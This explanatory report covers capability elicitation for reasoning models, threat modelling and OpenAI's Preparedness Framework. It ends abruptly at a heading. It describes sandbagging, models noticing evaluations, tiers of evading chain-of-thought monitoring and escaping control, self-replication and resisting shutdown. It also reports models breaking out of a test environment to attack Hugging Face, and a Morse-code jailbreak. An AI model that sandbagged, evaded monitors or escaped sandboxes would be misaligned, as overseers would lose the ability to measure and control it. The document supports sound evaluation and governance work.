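# Threat Modelling and Capability Elicitation for Reasoning Models

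## What is capability elicitation, and why are reasoning models harder to measure?

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show the most it can do on a task. Evaluators rewrite the prompt, supply tools, allow more time or more attempts, or train the model a little further. This matters most in the weeks before a release, when a developer wants to know whether the new model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. A poor result on these tests is a reason to release the model with lighter safeguards, but only if the model did badly because it lacks the ability. That is hard to check for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer or act, because their results depend so much on how long they run and what they are given to work with.

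### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it mostly to rank models. A dangerous-capability evaluation may use the same tasks, but it tests whether a model would enable someone to cause a specified harm that they could not cause otherwise. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, a model's ability to write fluent propaganda or explain uranium enrichment clearly matters little if the user still has no audience or no centrifuges.

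Applying that test requires a threat model, as *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, also points out. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with the AI model's help, by which steps, with which resources, and where the AI model makes the difference. For example, a criminal who already has ransomware and a way to collect payment wants to extort a hospital. He needs only a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's software, which the AI model might find for him.

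Evaluators then use the threat model to design tests, usually with experts in the relevant field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the Forum's member AI developers, gives several ways of doing so, which differ mainly in the resources they require. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, evaluators can often stop there. If it scores higher, they can pick a step that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as a laboratory skill that novices lack, and test whether the model supplies it. They can also simulate a large part of the scenario, for instance by having novices carry out a harmless version of the whole sequence, some with the model and some without.

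Testing safeguards is separate from capability elicitation, and the Forum's account leaves it out of scope. Safeguard tests check whether the finished product refuses a harmful request, or whether a filter catches the answer. Confusing the two can lead testers to underestimate a model, because a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A tester who asked in plain English, got a refusal and recorded that the model could not give such instructions would have been wrong about its capability.

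For this reason, developers often run capability tests on a helpful-only model, a variant that rarely refuses on safety grounds. If asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, it attempts an answer, which experts can then grade. The Frontier Model Forum justifies this practice by noting that even people with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that circumvent safety training) or a little further training.

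A capability evaluation also does not measure a model's propensity, meaning what it is disposed to do. The Singapore document treats propensity as something to assess separately, and CSIS observes that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious.

### How a reasoning model works

A developer first trains a network on an enormous body of text and other material, which gives it broad knowledge. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that suits mathematics and programming, where a machine can verify the result. The model receives a problem, writes out some working and gives an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the network to make the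 kind of working that led to a correct answer more likely. Over very many problems, the model learns habits such as splitting a task into parts or going back over a doubtful step, without anyone having to write those steps out for it.

The resulting text between question and answer is called the "chain of thought". The same report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then invents a justification for each line. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and the candle because being high up and being drowned are incidental to them, and settles on the coffee bean. Chains of thought can also be irrelevant or repetitive, according to the report, so a longer one does not guarantee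 a better answer.

The shift to reasoning models began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before it responds. By late 2026 such models are the norm. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, reasons on every request and, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), offers no way to turn the reasoning off. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per active business user to its frontier reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between April and November. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, one of these reasoning models, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured capability.

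For an evaluator, reasoning models are different because much of their performance comes from inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. When a model works on a proof for an hour instead of ten seconds, the extra chip time is inference compute. Evaluators usually limit it with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) that a model may read and write in one attempt. These budgets vary widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, a typical published evaluation stops at about 64,000 tokens, whereas *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to five million per attempt.

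Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, separate from the token budget, that controls how much reasoning they write before each response. McFadyen and colleagues set effort to high and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call to the model, but a single attempt at a task could include a great many calls.

The model rarely works alone. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In a simple scaffold, the model writes some reasoning and then a command, and the scaffold runs the command in a computer terminal and adds the output to the prompt. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. On long tasks the accumulated text would exceed what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold may have the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. The scaffold used by McFadyen and colleagues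 did this whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

All of these choices are part of elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds further techniques, including generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. Research cited by AISI estimates that such techniques help about as much as using five to twenty times the training computation. An evaluator who leaves them out risks an elicitation gap, the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. If testers record a success rate of 20% and a customer with a better scaffold later reaches 60%, the gap was 40 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, notes that the evaluation organisation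 Apollo Research had already observed in 2024 that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers provide them.

### One task, two results

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the source code of a file server and asks it to retrieve a password stored in a protected file on the server. The model has 50,000 tokens, no tools, and one attempt. It reads the code, identifies a plausible weakness, and writes an exploit it cannot run. The exploit contains a wrong memory address, and the evaluator records a failure.

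The evaluator then repeats the test on the same model, with its weights unchanged. This time the model has a command line, a running copy of the server, and up to five attempts of ten million tokens each. It runs the exploit, reads the error message, and corrects the address. That weakness still doesn't get it the password, so it looks for another, and on the fourth attempt it retrieves the password.

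The success proves that these weights suffice for the task under some conditions, and the failure cannot disprove that. But this is a very weak claim. Given enough attempts, a program that typed random characters would also eventually produce the password, despite having no hacking skill. A statement about capability therefore has to specify the conditions, and the only principled way to choose them is to ask who is expected to use the model, and how.

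The failed run may be the better guide to what a curious teenager could do with a chat window and a spare evening. A criminal group with a competent programmer could reproduce the successful run. A state's intelligence service could go well beyond it, in which case even the generous test understates what the service can do. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that performance at large budgets is informative about well-resourced actors, while performance at small budgets indicates how accessible a capability is to everybody else. They recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of inference compute instead of as a single number. Evaluators can then use the threat model to decide which part of the curve to examine.

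Money separates these users less than one might expect. At the standard price TecAdmin gives for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, an attempt of ten million tokens costs at most $400, and all five attempts cost at most $2,000. This assumes that the model's safeguards don't block the work. Skill may be scarcer than money. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the expertise they need to write good prompts and judge the output, and in their access to computation.

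The number of attempts should also depend on the threat model. An attacker with a private copy of the server can try a hundred times and need only one success, because they can see at once whether an exploit worked. Against a live network, each failure might alert the defenders. Someone following a laboratory protocol may have material for only one try, and no quick way to tell a good protocol from a bad one. The online checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends many attempts where they are relevant to the threat model, and gives coding as its example.

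Some developers have written this principle into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such rules, quotes one developer's commitment to scale its elicitation resources to those of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave it 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail on the resources it assumes those actors have. Without figures, nobody can tell from the rule whether 50,000 tokens or fifty million is the right budget for the file server. The figures also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders keep improving their prompts and tools after a release, so an ability that nobody could reach at launch may be within reach some months later. It suggests leaving a margin for this, or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

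### Three explanations of a low score

In the failed run, the model did not retrieve the password, and there are at least three quite different possible reasons.

The model may score low because it cannot do the task. For example, it may keep making the same mistake about how the server handles memory, even with better tools and a larger budget. This is the only explanation that justifies inferring low risk from a low score.

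A model may also fail because the test prevented it from succeeding. In the imagined case, the model had no way to run its own exploit, but a tool can also crash, a time limit can run out, or a scoring program can reject a correct answer. Relaxing the limits to see whether the score changes is often revealing for reasoning models, but it is not conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues point out that when a score stops rising with more tokens, the plateau may reflect a cap on the number of steps or a timeout, which the evaluator then mistakes for the limit of the model. Evaluators can also make the opposite error and blame the set-up for a limit of the model, since in some domains additional computation helps little, and long runs can even make performance worse. Someone has to read the transcripts to see where the attempts failed.

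The remaining possibility is that the model did not try. It may have refused, either openly or by giving a half-finished answer, and using a helpful-only variant deals with much of that. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it would in real use because it is being evaluated, is harder to address. A larger token budget may not help, because the model can keep holding back however many tokens it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common over the preceding year for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

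These explanations can also combine. For example, a model may give up early on a task that it could not have finished within its budget anyway. An evaluator who wants to conclude that an ability is absent must therefore rule out both of the other explanations, and evidence that rules out one may not help rule out the other. In June 2025, the Singapore Consensus judged that tests were generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

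## How does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework turn a threat model into a decision?

A developer with a release date has to decide on imperfect evidence, because it can't wait until its tests can rule out a harmful capability. Outsiders have more reason to trust the decision if the developer set its rules before seeing the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one such set of rules. Version 2 is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still using it when it classed Astra as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI chooses which harms to prepare for and describes what a model would have to be able to do to make each one much more likely. It then tests new models for those abilities and uses the results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

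### Which harms count

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An extortion attack on a single hospital would fall far below this threshold, even if several patients died. OpenAI handles lesser harms through its other safety policies, and says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

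To decide which capabilities to track, OpenAI applies five criteria to the risk that each one creates:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the severe-harm bar.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that actor's means using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
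- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A capability could be dangerous enough to track and still fail the criteria because nobody knows how to test for it. Nuclear weapons come close to this case. OpenAI argues that much of the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and it does not track nuclear capability the way it tracks biological capability.

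Three areas meet all five criteria, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories: Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable). OpenAI maintains a threat model for each area, which its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, must approve. OpenAI then derives two capability thresholds from each threat model.

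### High and Critical

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A novice who makes a known pathogen with a model's help follows an existing route, because trained people could already make it. An expert who uses a model to design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones follows a new route.

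| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
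| AI Self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational advances in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also secure the model against theft and misuse during development. In biology and chemistry, the safeguards target malicious users. In cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against the model itself once the company uses it widely in-house. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. For AI Self-improvement, the framework specifically requires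 only security controls at High.

At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

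OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator of Critical self-improvement and the speed of progress a lagging one. The speed test is the most precise threshold in the framework, since anyone with the company's records could check whether an advance like that from o1 to o3 now takes about four weeks. But the acceleration must last for several months, so OpenAI may have built several generations of stronger models by the time the evidence is complete.

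### The Research Categories

OpenAI places five further areas in its Research Categories, which it thinks could lead to severe harm but does not yet see a case for tracking fully. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code. The other two areas are Sandbagging, and Nuclear and Radiological.

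Models receive no High or Critical rating in these areas, but findings in them can still affect a release. For Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model causes the harm of its own accord, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. For sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate this bound. Evaluators would need it mainly when they don't know how much the model is holding back, so they would have to guess.

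### How a test result becomes a decision

The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents meant only for internal use if they substantially advance the frontier. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), may trigger another review. Smaller or modified versions of a model below the High threshold are normally exempt, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly.

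OpenAI intends its evaluations to approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model "could extract from the deployment candidate model". Evaluators are to use the highest-capability system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They should also tailor their effort to the access attackers will have. For instance, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. OpenAI still regards any one-time elicitation "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It commits to following these improvements and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

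OpenAI doesn't specify a token budget or a number of attempts in the clause, so the reasoning model's short and long runs on the file server could both comply with it if they used the top settings and the best scaffold.

Reasoning models also changed the pace of testing. In the framework, OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to reasoning advances, which can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, adds that such improvements sometimes come without a major new training run. Experts cannot repeat a two-month laboratory study for every update, so OpenAI first runs Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that signals the model may have reached High or Critical.

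OpenAI checks the results of the automated tests with slower methods, which it calls Deep Dives. A Deep Dive may be experts probing the model by hand, a laboratory study by an outside organisation, or anything else the SAG requests.

Suppose OpenAI has set an indicative threshold of 70% on an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting. Staff run the test on a new model and send the score to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read it. If the model scores 62%, the SAG may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. If it scores 78%, the SAG can declare the threshold crossed or order a Deep Dive to check whether the score is misleading.

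OpenAI describes the 62% result as a lower bound, and a better scaffold might have brought the model to 75%. Yet OpenAI may end its inquiry on the basis of the 62% result. Whether this is safe depends on how far below the level of real danger OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds. OpenAI says that it takes the uncertainty into account, but the framework gives neither the thresholds nor the size of the margin.

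If a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives, such as different deployment conditions. All its recommendations go to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.

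### What changed from the first version

OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That version also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because it did not use them in its work. The first version grouped self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication into a single category, Model Autonomy. Version 2 made self-improvement a Tracked Category and left the other two for further research because OpenAI considered their threat models not mature enough.

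OpenAI also changed how it tests safeguards. It used to rerun the capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses the test questions may still answer them when jailbroken. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately, for example by paying people to find jailbreaks.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It argues that the risk does not fit its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems need societal solutions. It says it handles persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

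### A second framework, written for the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, brings back persuasion as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. It also covers cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It serves a legal purpose, both as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires of developers and as the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

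The legal document sets a much lower harm threshold than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The framework's threshold starts at thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars.

The capability thresholds did not also fall, although a model presumably needs less skill to help kill fifty people than to help kill thousands. The Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers for most of its risks, and in biology and cybersecurity its descriptions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat those of High and Critical almost word for word. Tier 1 covers weaker models, such as one that gives an attacker no more help than public sources would. OpenAI promises safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it does not fix them for each tier or put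 a figure on "acceptable".

The tiers for loss of control are new, and they describe deception more fully than the Preparedness Framework does. At Tier 1, a model may notice it is being evaluated if prompted to, and may subtly underperform when told to. At Tier 2, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At Tier 3, such monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. It has no tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing before release.

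OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests are rule-out evaluations, which can only help show that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails one probably lacks the capability, but a model that passes does not necessarily have it, so OpenAI may be unable to tell whether that model has crossed the threshold. The company reports that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

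This is a sensible way to handle the elicitation gap because it makes doubt a reason for more safeguards. But OpenAI gives it as an example of what it has done before and does not commit to doing it again. OpenAI used similar language in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. About three weeks later, it concluded that the model had them.

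### Objections, and OpenAI's reasons

Many of the thresholds depend on words that competent experts could interpret differently. Help to novices has to be "meaningful", and targets have to be "reasonably hardened". OpenAI maintains that its thresholds describe concrete things a model might do, and that the indicative thresholds give evaluators something to measure. Outsiders can do little to check this, because the document doesn't include the numbers for the indicative thresholds.

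A fixed public score would also have problems, however. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* compares models on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Models could go from far below a threshold on such a test to easily passing it within a few releases, and the score wouldn't show whether a model could break into a real company. The same post describes High more concretely, as including models that can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws. Experts can check a description like that against what a model has done, which seems a better way to reduce vagueness than publishing a pass mark.

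The SAG can also look beyond the scores. OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and mentions the soundness of the test methods as one factor. The SAG needs some of this freedom so that it doesn't have to trust a scoring program that turns out to reject correct answers. But the same freedom also allows the group to explain away a high score that would delay a release.

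The procedure offers some protection here, because it describes clearing a model without further work only when scores stay below the indicative thresholds. A high score should therefore lead to at least a Deep Dive. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes. Outsiders can therefore often see that the SAG exercised judgment, but may not see enough to assess it.

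The marginal-risk clause has attracted attention because it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. For example, refusing to help a hacker does little good if he can get the same help from an unprotected model.

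That argument is strongest when the rival model is an equal substitute. If the rival is harder to obtain or weaker at one crucial step, OpenAI's safeguards still prevent some harm, and OpenAI itself judges whether that is so. The promise to stay more protective is also weaker than it sounds, because if every careful developer adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above the least careful developer's without breaking the promise. The SAG also already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and OpenAI does not say whether it would disclose that this had decided the outcome.

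The leaders who make the final decision also answer for OpenAI's commercial success. They appoint the SAG's chair, appoint its members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI only hints at why, saying that the SAG should not be able to "filibuster", that is, to block a release by failing to reach a view. That concern would justify a deadline for the SAG's advice, but it is a poor reason to let leadership act without any advice. The board's power to reverse a decision is the main counterweight, but the framework does not require the board to approve a release beforehand, and a reversal cannot recall weights that OpenAI has already published.

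### The rewrite of August 2026

Most of the framework's checks come before deployment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models caused harm at an earlier stage, when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The framework allowed OpenAI to assess a model during development if forecasts justified it, but it barely covered the ordinary training runs and evaluations in which a model with tools can do damage.

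On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the need for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* made the stronger claim that a rewrite was already in progress. OpenAI gave no date for a new version.

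OpenAI changed its practice before it changed the framework's text. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. None of these requirements appears in version 2 of the framework, so OpenAI's blog posts are the only basis the public has for holding the company to them.

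OpenAI has been slower to update its written rules. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework, so it had not yet made the update it had expected to make before any model reached that level. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether that framework would be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

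OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI had promised this wider scope in August, but it does not appear to have issued version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by 18 November. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

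The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin points out that both sides agree that senior staff now divide these responsibilities by subject, so the disagreement is largely about whether that arrangement still amounts to a team.

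Some of the people involved have certainly changed jobs or left. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team, is still at the company but now focuses on AI systems that can improve themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke has left.

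The reorganisation does not change the formal decision procedure, because version 2 gives the formal role to the SAG, not to the Preparedness team. But the SAG depends on the threat models and test results that staff bring to it. Dividing that work by subject may well improve the biology and cybersecurity tests individually. It could also make staff more likely to miss a risk that involves both subjects, such as a model with the hacking skills to tamper with the system that scores its biology test.

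## Why do reasoning models need new threat models?

The threat models that the Safety Advisory Group approves determine what OpenAI's staff test, so the tests will usually miss whatever those threat models leave out. People who wrote threat models for chatbots could make four assumptions that don't hold well for reasoning models: that a person acts and the model only advises, that every paying user gets about the same ability, that this ability stays fixed once training ends, and that the danger begins with release.

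### From attacker to test

In the hospital example, analysts start with an actor and a goal, here a small criminal group that wants a ransom. They list what the group already has, including the ransomware, one competent programmer and $50,000. They then write out the pathway, meaning the steps from those resources to the payment, and look for the bottleneck, the step where such groups usually fail. Here the bottleneck is finding a flaw in the hospital's software, so the analysts ask whether the model removes that bottleneck.

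Next, the analysts estimate the uplift, meaning how much better the group does with the model than with the tools it would otherwise have. If such groups find a usable flaw within a year 5% of the time without the model and 40% of the time with it, the uplift is 35 percentage points. Analysts can't run this comparison on real criminals, so they choose an ability they can observe instead. For example, they could give the model software of similar quality, containing a flaw that only the testers know about, and record how often it finds the flaw.

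CSIS compares causing harm to reaching a gate by ladder, where the rungs are the actor's resources and a model may supply some of the missing ones. On this view, a model matters most to an actor who already has almost everything else needed. A novice may be far from able to cause the harm even with the model's help, while a state may have been able to cause it without the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often describe the threat actor too vaguely. Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Developers would specify these before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise,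 a developer with a worrying result could decide afterwards that no realistic attacker would have had so much help.

The threat model matters more for some kinds of test than for others. A relative capability assessment, which compares a model with an older one, requires little more than choosing relevant benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can complete one within days, but warns that a new ability such as extended reasoning may need separate assessment, even if the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. This quick comparison is therefore unreliable when a developer first adds reasoning to its models.

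A bottleneck assessment tests the one step that experts consider decisive, so it doesn't work if they choose the wrong step. A test of whether a model can find a flaw in the hospital's software will miss the danger from a model that can't find one but can talk an employee into revealing a password. The Forum adds that an attacker might combine two models, each of which fails the test alone.

A threat simulation runs a large part of the pathway, so it does not depend on choosing the right bottleneck. But the organisers give participants a goal, materials and a laboratory, which real attackers would have to find for themselves.

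### The attacker's budget

Training a better model improves results for every user, while extra inference compute improves them only for the person who pays for it, who can concentrate it on a few tasks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that a company that stole a model's weights to run a rival chatbot would gain less than before, because it would still have to pay to run the model for all its customers. But someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons needs good answers to only a few questions and can spend heavily on each, so more models can reach the level they need.

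Evaluators can include the attacker's budget in the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents on security tasks, counts a hacking exercise as solved only if the model's tokens cost no more than a given budget. Evaluators can then find the success rate for an attacker who can spend $10 or $1,000 per exercise.

The table below does something similar for the file server, where the model has to retrieve a protected password. The budgets are invented, and the number of attempts is based on Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens.

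| | Lone novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running the model | $200 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Number of attempts | 100 of 50,000 tokens each | 125 of ten million tokens each | 25,000 of ten million tokens each |
| Tools | The product as sold | A command line and a simple scaffold | Scaffolds that specialists build for the task |
| Ability to fine-tune | None | Limited, on open-weight models | Extensive, including on any weights it has stolen |
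| Access to feedback | Error messages he may not understand | A private copy of the server, and a programmer to read the results | Copies of many systems, and experts on each |

A single attempt of 50,000 tokens costs about $2, so even the novice can afford a hundred. But he can't check which of his exploits works, so the criminal group, which can, gets more from each additional dollar. A test that varies only the token budget would not measure this difference.

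High running costs do exclude some actors, at least for a while. The novice can't afford even one attempt of ten million tokens, which costs up to $400. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one index of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 per year. At that rate, the $400 attempt would cost less than $6 a year later. The estimate is rough, since other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Even at a factor of 27, price would protect the file server from the novice for only a year or so. A threat model should therefore include an actor's time horizon as well as his budget.

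Prices can fall while the best results become more expensive. Ord raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* for the increasingly long tasks agents can complete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that costs have not risen relative to what a human would charge. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. If this also holds for hacking, a group that could afford to hire an expert can easily afford the model, and the group no longer has to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

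It also matters whether an attacker's money buys more skill or only more work. Searching the software of a thousand hospitals costs about a thousand times as much as searching one hospital's, but it doesn't require a more capable model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a similar point about measuring progress. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises but doesn't answer the question of whether a single $100,000 query might do something drastically better than a $100 query could, such as solving an open research problem. If so, the state in the table has abilities that the other two can't afford. If not, the state's money mostly lets it attack more targets.

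### When a test covers the attacker

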